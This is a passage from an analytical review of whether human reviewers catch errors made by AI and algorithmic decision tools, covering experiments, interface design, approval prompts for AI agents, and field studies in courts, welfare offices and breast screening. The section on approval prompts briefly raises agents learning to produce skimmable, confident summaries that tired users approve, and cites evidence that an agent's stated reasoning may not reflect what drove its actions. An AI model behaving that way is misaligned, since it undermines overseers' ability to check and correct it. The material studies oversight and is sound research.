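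A reviewer who receives a risk score and a list of reasons is more like the participants in the older experiment than like someone solving a problem with a chatbot. Evidence that people and AI can work well together is therefore weak support for having a person approve finished decisions.

Specialists sometimes avoid most of the harm from AI errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI help in only 0.6% of observations, and pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2%. Those percentages include cases in which the AI was right, so they do not show how often pathologists rejected a wrong answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct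 diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. Both trials are good evidence for giving physicians AI, but these comparisons do not show that physicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

### Objections to the laboratory evidence

One objection is that many participants are not experts. People recruited online for small payments may not know or care much about fake hotel reviews. In the 2026 meta-analysis, these workers benefited less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 one found no clear difference.

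Expertise alone does not solve the problem, since the dermatologists, radiologists and hiring professionals were all working in or near their own fields.

The stakes in these experiments are also low. Bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned €4.40 on average, and nobody was denied a real loan. A physician who might harm a patient has a stronger reason to check carefully. Real reviewers may have quotas, though, while participants in an experiment have all the time they need.

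A more serious objection is that the professionals had no outside information. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave them and the AI the same facts about each applicant, and Amin and colleagues' model predicts that a person adds least in this situation. A real recruiter can learn more by phoning a former employer. The professionals in the interviews thought that judging an individual's circumstances was their main contribution, and the experiment gave them no chance to do it. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate reviewers who can gather new facts, but still be a fair guide to those who only reread what the AI has already processed.

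Other features of experiments probably make reviewers look better than they would at work. The AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong 27% of the time, and research on rare targets suggests that participants would have missed a larger share of errors if errors had been rare. People also adjust too little to an AI's record. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagram tasks, then let them bid for the chance to use it on a task worth 50 cents. Judging by the tool's record, that chance was worth about 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, but the average bids were 27 and 21 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may partly explain the low bids. Failures on easy tasks did not discourage them significantly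 more than failures on hard ones.

Experiments are also short. Each dermatologist answered 16 questions and each recruiter or banker judged 12 pairs, while a caseworker may review thousands of files a year. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. Over time, reviewers might learn when to trust the AI, start to ignore its warnings, or gradually stop checking, and a trial that covers only their first dozen cases cannot show which of these happens.

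## Experiments on interface design

The same reviewer may catch more or fewer of an AI's errors depending on what appears on the screen and when. People judge better if they consider a case before seeing a wrong AI answer, but much of that benefit can disappear once they see the answer. Explanations and confidence scores help in some experiments and do harm in others. There is less evidence on the buttons and prompts that reviewers use to accept or reject an output, although government agencies and software companies already depend on them.

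### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Many public-sector systems show the AI's answer first and ask an official to confirm or change it. This encourages anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or opinion one sees and adjust it too little. The official may never form an independent view of the case.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's rating before or after making their own judgment. They modelled two experiments on RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether prison inmates will reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged three defendants. Each case came with seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and a supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or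 low. The AI's rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a final judgment on a separate screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The AI was wrong in the third case, and the table shows how many participants judged that case correctly.

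| Step | AI's answer first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, without the AI's answer on screen | 37% | 66% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's answer | 34% | 43% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong answer did far better at first. After they saw it, the number who were right fell from 49 to 32, so at least 17 people abandoned a correct judgment. The final decision, which is the one an organisation acts on, was right for 43% of this group and 37% of the group that saw the AI first. With about 75 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

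The AI's wrong advice mostly made people hedge rather than copy it. At the end of the confirmation step, only 25 of the 150 people gave the AI's answer and 58 gave the right one, so the other 67 chose "medium". A medium rating can still harm a defendant if a court treats it more strictly than a low one.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, judged nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. The researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements and asked for personal judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI disagreed, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer gave an average of 18, and those who judged after seeing it gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI disagreed, the averages were 80 and 71.

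When the AI was right, the two groups' averages differed by only two to four points. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct advice helps less than wrong advice harms. The difference may have been small because the cases were easy, and people who judged without help were already close to the correct end of the scale. Correct advice would probably help more in a difficult case.

Judging first again did not help people avoid the AI's errors once they had seen its answer. After seeing it, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

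An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, had a more encouraging result. Participants estimated the probability that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then gave another. The results may differ because Green and Chen's participants revised their own estimate, whereas Agudo's had to confirm or modify the AI's. Reviewers may find it easier to keep their own answer when the screen starts from it, but neither experiment tested that feature on its own.

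Agudo and colleagues suggest letting a person decide first, then using the AI to warn of possible mistakes, and having another person or a committee settle disagreements. This resembles the tie-breaking design that Berger and colleagues simulated. Someone who has just seen a confident warning that contradicts their decision then does not have to decide alone whether to change it.

### Cognitive forcing and its costs

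Asking for a judgment first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think analytically before they can finish a task. The idea draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Reviewers who have approved fifty routine cases are probably thinking fast, and they do not easily slow down for the next one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with a similar one that contained less. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion performed better, and followed the suggestion less often, than people who saw it first. Some people in every group that received wrong suggestions still followed them.

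Other versions require less of users. Mitchell and colleagues list designs that let users choose whether and when to see the AI's answer, and designs that prompt them at important moments with questions such as "What evidence would change your mind?" A prompt takes seconds, but a reviewer can answer it without reopening the file, whereas a reviewer who has to commit to a decision must at least reach one.

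If deciding a case unaided takes ten minutes and checking an AI's answer takes two, requiring reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer adds about 133 hours of work per 1,000 cases, which cancels all the time the AI would have saved. An employer could reserve the method for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, but would then have to identify those cases without relying on the AI's assessment of them.

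Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a software company that designs for customer satisfaction has a reason to leave such features out. A benefits agency can require its staff to use them, but resentful caseworkers may enter any answer that gets them to the next screen, much as Bainbridge's plant operators wrote down readings without noticing what they were.

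### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation helps reviewers if it makes correct and incorrect outputs easier to tell apart. If it only makes the AI more convincing, reviewers accept more of both. They then wrongly change fewer correct outputs (*f* in the accuracy formula falls) but also catch fewer errors (*d* falls).

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Interventions to improve this, such as explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. This count gives small and large effects equal weight. The participants were novices in 20 of the studies, so the review provides little evidence about experienced caseworkers or physicians.

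Explanations seem most likely to help when they point to something the reviewer can check. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians could use the AI's cited sources to catch its errors, but the sources also made some errors more persuasive.

It is hard to check a score using a list of the factors behind it. Suppose software rates a claimant as high risk because of three recent changes of address. The caseworker can confirm the moves, but they do not show whether the claim is honest. The list may accurately describe how the software reached its rating and still lead the caseworker to accept a wrong one.

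Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also cite evidence that an AI agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so a reviewer who finds that reasoning sensible may not have checked the real basis for the decision.

Work by Steyvers and colleagues, cited in *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026), shows that designers can also adjust the length of explanations to bring users' trust closer to what the model knows. Presumably a careless choice of length could move trust the wrong way. Chappidi and colleagues identified 17 roles that people give language models in decision-making, and compared model outputs for several of these roles on real diagnostic cases. The choice of role could change the output, so asking for a second opinion instead of a verdict may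 alter the advice itself as well as its presentation. Chappidi and colleagues did not test whether reviewers caught more errors.

Official guidance reflects the mixed evidence. The EDPS lists the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight among "flawed assumptions", yet also recommends that systems explain their decisions. Gaube and colleagues say that explanations and information about uncertainty may be necessary for effective oversight. These positions are compatible if reviewers need some explanation of an output but cannot rely on that explanation to reveal the output's errors.

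A confidence score can help an organisation identify which cases need a person. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and changes one in twenty of its correct answers to wrong ones. The AI is still right in 9,000 of 10,000 decisions, but it now also labels each answer as confident or unsure.

| | AI confident | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 8,000 | 2,000 |
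| Errors the AI makes | 200 | 800 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 100 | 400 |
| Correct answers the reviewer spoils | 390 | 60 |
| Net change in correct decisions | −290 | +340 |

Reviewing every case raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. Reviewing only the low-confidence cases raises it to 93.4% with a fifth of the work, but leaves all 200 high-confidence errors uncorrected, which may be unacceptable if they include the most harmful ones.

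The gain depends on how well the labels separate correct answers from errors. If the AI labelled 2,000 random cases as unsure, the same reviewer would correct 100 errors in them and make 90 correct answers wrong. A design that improves accuracy may not improve acceptance. In Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment, a bank employee checked only low-confidence decisions, and participants thought the process no fairer than full automation.

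A simpler design tells reviewers how often the system is right overall. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw the prediction of a program they knew was 68% accurate. They changed their answer in only a minority of cases. The experiment cannot show whether they resisted because they knew the program's accuracy or because they had made their own prediction first.

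### The effort of disagreeing

Reviewers who spot a possible error still have to decide whether correcting it is worth the effort. Suppose an official thinks that accepting a bad recommendation and rejecting a good one are each as bad as losing ten minutes. If accepting and rejecting take equal effort, the official should reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting also requires a written reason that takes four minutes, it is worthwhile only when the official is at least 70% sure the recommendation is wrong. With that requirement, an official who thinks a mistake is less bad than losing four minutes will never reject anything.

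The UK Home Office reportedly built such an imbalance into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which action officials should consider next. Officials reportedly have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

The Home Office explained its position on the tool during a freedom of information dispute, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, decided in November 2024. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in a separate casework system. The department added that the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application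 or bail and is not a trained model.

This account neither confirms nor contradicts the reported rule about reasons, but it shows that accepting also takes some work, so the imbalance may be smaller than the rule suggests. The tool's user guides would be better evidence, but the Home Office gave the person who requested them only redacted copies in October 2024. The ICO allowed it to withhold the rest because the details could help people evade immigration controls.

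Encouraging officials to reject bad recommendations may not be enough if each rejection takes even a little extra work. Where a system is nearly always right and officials overrule it too readily, that extra work will prevent more errors than it causes, but it still makes officials a weaker safeguard for the individual. Designers can also use written reasons to learn why a recommendation failed. The Home Office could keep this benefit without making rejection more work than acceptance by asking for an equally short reason for each.

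Disagreeing with RisCanvi takes more work than agreeing with it. Agudo and colleagues report that a second person must validate any change an official makes to its risk estimate, and that officials disagree with the software only 3.2% of the time. The second check may discourage disagreement, but officials may also agree with most estimates. The experiments on defendants had a smaller imbalance, since confirming took one click and modifying also required a choice from a list. Both groups had the same buttons, so the results do not show how much the extra step mattered.

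### Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times during one task, for example before it edits a file or runs a command. Mitchell and colleagues call the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". The user also wants the task finished, and so has a reason to let the agent continue.

Small lapses add up over many steps. If 2% of an agent's requests are harmful and the user catches half of those, each request has a 1% chance of leading to harm. Over 50 independent requests, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is about 39%.

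Users therefore look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also fear that if tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, agents trained on those approvals may learn to produce more of them.

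The argument is based on earlier research and users' accounts of fatigue, and includes no figures for how often people approve requests. An approval rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because if one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it.

The proposals in the table aim to reduce the number of prompts, direct attention to the important ones, or check whether people are still attentive.

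| Proposal | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | The agent takes specified actions without asking and needs approval for the rest |
| Automated pre-checks | Software verifies whatever does not require human judgment |
| Batch review | The agent completes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together |
| Action gating | The agent stops before a consequential step and may offer a choice of options |
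| Canaries | The organisation plants known errors and records whether the reviewer catches them |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation looks for faster reviews, less disagreement or fewer requests for information |
| Breaks and shifts | No one person supervises a long task without rest |
| Role separation | The person who approves an output does not benefit from its approval |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these measures but do not test the combination. Some involve trade-offs. Bounded autonomy leaves the person at best on the loop for routine steps, so it is safe only if someone has drawn the boundary well. Batch review gives the user a fuller picture but lets mistakes accumulate before the user sees them. It suits edits to a draft better than payments or emails, which the user cannot take back.

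Canaries, or planted errors, are the most useful for measurement because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. It can therefore estimate the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which an approval rate does not show. Canaries also make errors more frequent, which helps because people tend to miss rare ones. A small number gives only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know how they are measured may also learn to score well without checking more carefully.

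Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that users will fail to adapt. Better explanations and logs, another proposed solution, may help, but tired users may not read them.

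### Redesigning the benefit-fraud screen

In DWP's check on Universal Credit advances, staff already judge each request without seeing the model's rating, which is the best-supported of these designs. A redesign should keep the rating hidden even after they decide. In the first experiment on defendants, showing people the AI's wrong answer after they had decided led at least 17 of 49 to abandon a correct judgment.

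Instead of asking the same employee to look again, DWP could send each proposed refusal to a colleague who sees neither the rating nor the first decision, and refuse the advance only if both employees would. This adapts the suggestion by Agudo and colleagues that another person should settle disagreements. DWP would have to mix in some requests that the first employee approved, so that the colleague couldn't assume every file was a proposed refusal.

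Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged requests are fraudulent, and each employee refuses 80% of the fraudulent requests and 10% of the honest ones. One employee would wrongly refuse 80 honest claimants and miss 40 frauds. If two employees had to agree on each refusal and their mistakes were independent, they would wrongly refuse eight honest claimants and miss 72 frauds. At the average advance of about £570, the 32 additional missed frauds would cost about £18,000, and 72 more honest claimants would get their money. Checking the 240 proposed refusals would take 40 hours at ten minutes each, plus the time spent on the other requests mixed in with them. Two colleagues with the same training would probably misread some of the same files, so the real gain would be smaller.

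The screen should direct staff to evidence they can check and leave out the model's reasoning. The dermatology experiment suggests that people resist a wrong answer when they can see that the evidence does not support it. Every file, including those from the control group, could link to the same types of original records, such as identity documents, bank details and previous claims, so that the links would not reveal which files the model had flagged.

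Paying a claim and refusing it should take equal effort, to avoid the imbalance reported at the Home Office. In both cases, the employee would name the record the decision was based on and give a one-line reason. If DWP later gave staff an AI agent, it could collect documents without asking, but would have to stop and ask before sending a refusal. This follows the proposals for bounded autonomy and action gating, and limits prompts to the step that could leave someone without money.

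The model's score would still determine which requests staff check. The confidence-score example shows that this works only if the score separates good cases from bad, so DWP should use its control group to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

DWP should also plant test files with known answers, including honest claims that look suspicious. It currently counts reviewers' decisions as correct, so its statistics cannot reveal wrongful refusals. If staff refused 10 of 100 honest test claims, DWP could estimate that they wrongly refuse between 5% and 18% of similar real claims. Managers should use the results to improve the process and keep them out of individual performance reviews.

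DWP could test whether the redesign works by randomly assigning requests to the old and new procedures and putting the same test files in both. It would also need to compare waiting times, since flagging already delays honest claimants.

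## Evidence from courts, welfare offices and hospitals

Studies of deployed systems capture the caseloads, supervisors, outside information and real consequences that laboratory experiments mostly leave out. But in a court or a welfare office, often nobody ever learns the right answer to a case, whereas laboratory researchers know it for every case they use.

If a judge denies a defendant bail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes they can observe. They cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026), a judge may have jailed someone because of something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo. Judges may also have aims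 other than preventing the outcome the AI predicts. A long sentence for someone unlikely to reoffend may look like a bad prediction when the judge meant it as punishment for a serious crime.

### A trial of risk scores in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin ran the first randomised field trial of risk scores in judges' decisions. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple points system that uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond, which costs the person nothing, or cash bail, which they must deposit before release. The judge, in practice a court commissioner, saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings and was free to ignore it.

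Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial, to compare decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. They counted it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or to give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

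Nobody can observe the first kind of mistake, unnecessary cash bail, in an individual case, but random assignment lets researchers compare how often it happens in the two groups. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. Because they were assigned randomly, about the same number in each would behave well on a signature bond, although nobody knows that number. If 700 people in the first group get a signature bond and behave well, and only 680 in the second do, then about 20 more people in the second group faced cash bail unnecessarily.

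The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which the researchers also calculated for hearings where the judge did not see them.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge required cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

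There is little sign of rubber-stamping. The judge gave a signature bond in 162 (48%) of the 335 cases where the judge knew the PSA had recommended cash bail. Seeing the PSA moved some decisions towards its recommendations, but it did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong, nor did it make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

No court let the PSA decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened if one had. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, they couldn't observe how the person would have behaved without cash bail. These cases make up less than a tenth of the total. By considering the best and worst possible outcomes for them, the researchers set limits on how much better or worse than the judge the PSA would have been.

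Used alone, the PSA would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. When the outcome was violent crime, its overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The researchers found no clear difference in how often the PSA and the judge would have given a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly the better choice if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the researchers could not tell which was better. They also tested Llama 3, a language model now well behind the best, and found it harsher than the judge.

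The judge made better decisions than the PSA would have made alone, but using the PSA did not improve the judge's decisions. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people who were better than the AI usually gained something from working with it.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Yet 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

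The researchers offer two likely explanations. First, the PSA did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people, since those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, bail seems to have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction and a perfect reviewer could have changed few outcomes.

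The design may also have hidden some effects. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA and might have applied lessons from the PSA cases to the others, which would make the two groups look more alike. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues had earlier tested for such spillover and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

### Judges who know when to disagree

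The Wisconsin judge did better than a weak algorithm, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions in another US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. Both groups had facts that the algorithm did not use, but only the better judges gave weight to the right ones. The study covered 62 judges, so the successful group contained only about six.

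Judges also get little feedback on which facts matter. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, also covered in the review, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. Following the researchers' algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Nobody has tested those figures in a courtroom, and the Wisconsin evidence suggests that judges may not follow a recommendation even when they see it.

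Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that judges do not rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations fell over time, the opposite of what growing automation bias would produce. However, when Virginia judges departed from the recommendations, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

Recommendations can still matter in close cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in close cases. Albright suggests that judges may follow such a recommendation because a mistake would harm them less than if they had released someone against the algorithm's advice.

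### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced an unplanned test of whether reviewers follow wrong scores. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using a tool that summarises hundreds of pieces of administrative data in a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that a child will be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

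The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, which made some scores too high or too low. Most were close to the correct value, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers did, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

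| What the worker saw | Share of reports that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| Any "mandatory" label | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |

Workers were good at catching danger that the score understated. If a case should have had a "mandatory" label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. They were less good at catching false alarms. They rejected 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels, and the remaining mistaken ones still led to an investigation. When a score below the "mandatory" level overstated the risk, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected for it. Workers may have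 considered a needless investigation less serious than missing a child in danger, and the need for a supervisor's approval also pushed them toward investigating.

They did not simply ignore the tool. The share of all reports that they investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that met the criteria for a "mandatory" label. After the change, investigators also opened a new case for 21% of investigated reports, up from 18%.

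The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it cannot establish which children were in danger. The investigators' decisions provide a second check. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the rest. This supports the workers' judgment, but the check cannot cover reports that workers turned away.

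Workers could have done all this without realising any score was wrong. They heard the call and could look up the original records, so they may have formed their own view and given the score limited weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. But they might then have trusted the displayed data and stopped checking the records. The workers limited the damage in individual cases, but someone still had to find and fix the fault.

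*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them. The evidence from the hotline is a notable exception and suggests that people sometimes can.

### Job centres that accepted nearly everything

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and the third, which covered about 30% of people, offered little in practice. Clerks had the final say, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they changed the result in just under 1% of cases. Later research puts the share below 4%.

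Job centres do not seem to have thought the profiles were accurate enough to justify the low override rate. In a government evaluation, 44% of them said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks accepted the results mostly because they lacked time to consider them in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it.

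It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. Under the law, help was supposed to match individual needs, but the labour ministry adjusted the scoring formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. A clerk who looked closely at someone's needs could disagree with the profile without finding any error in the calculation.

The override rate understates the clerks' influence. Practice varied between offices, and some clerks adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted, which would count as agreement with the computer. These hidden overrides may help the person at the desk, but they leave no record that could show the ministry that the system was failing.

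| | Allegheny County hotline | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The call itself and the original records | An interview with the person, recorded as answers from fixed lists |
| Time | Enough to examine the records | Often too little to consider the result in detail |
| Authority | Free to depart from most scores, with a supervisor's approval needed to drop "mandatory" cases | Free to change any profile, but with a justification and a fear of repercussions |
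| Overrides | 34% of "mandatory" labels | Just under 1% of profiles in early statistics |

The override rates are not directly comparable, because the hotline's figure covers only its highest-risk cases. Polish clerks met the people they were profiling and could have learned information the software lacked, so a lack of information cannot fully explain why they made so few changes. Both systems made it harder to disagree than to agree. Hotline workers still sought approval to drop a third of "mandatory" cases, while Polish clerks had little time to justify a change and expected to suffer for making one.

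*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation. It adds the effects of policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. These affect which remedy will work, since training clerks to resist automation bias would do little for those who already doubt the result but have no time to challenge it.

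### One radiologist or two

Unlike a bail court, a breast screening programme can count many of its misses, so researchers can better check whether its decisions were right. Women whose scans look suspicious have further tests, and many of the cancers that screening misses cause symptoms before the next appointment (doctors call these interval cancers).

In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read each scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to one in which AI software helped decide how many radiologists read each scan. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read scans scored 1–9 and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists while they read, according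 to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The later results are stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with no significant rise in false positives. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening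 correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding early. A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence. The trial's result suggests a fall but is not yet conclusive.

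MASAI resembles the design in which a reviewer concentrates on the cases where the AI is unsure. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut implies that roughly seven out of eight scans had only one reader. This is safe only if the score assigns most cancers to two readers. In the study of different software versions, 87% of the cancers that screening had found scored 10 with the version that MASAI used. The other 13% would have had only one reader, as would more than half of the interval cancers, since only 45% of those scored 10.

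Sorting the scans may also help with the problem of rare targets. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. If an eighth of the scans contain 87% of the cancers, cancer is about seven times as common in that group as in screening overall. Radiologists who know this have good reason to examine those scans more closely.

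The trial compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists, so it is good evidence that the software can replace many second readings. It had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributes. It also tested the sorting and the reading support together, so it cannot separate their effects. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This approach did better than conventional reading, but it saves less work than the first trial's approach because both radiologists still read every scan.

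Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4 with physicians found no clear benefit. Wang and Baiocchi point out that such a result may reflect how a tool delivers its help rather than the quality of that help. Goh's physicians had to decide for themselves how to use the chatbot. In MASAI, the software changed how many people read each scan, so part of its effect did not depend on whether a radiologist chose to take its advice.

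### Conditions for working review

None of these studies randomly varied how much time or authority reviewers had, so the evidence for particular working conditions comes from comparing very different workplaces, though some of these comparisons are persuasive.

Reviewers need evidence that does not come from the AI's output. Hotline workers could work around a wrong score because they could still see the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. Reviewers also need to know how to weigh the evidence. Some judges, for example, gave too much importance to an out-of-state address.

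An agency that relies on each clerk to examine every result must fund the time this takes. Otherwise, it can direct more human attention to the cases most likely to need it, as the Swedish screening programme did in the trial.

Formal authority to override a system is not enough if staff risk blame for using it. Polish clerks could change any profile, but changing one exposed them to blame in a way that accepting it did not. If managers investigate only the overrides that go wrong, staff learn to accept everything. Investigating mistaken acceptances just as closely would remove that incentive.

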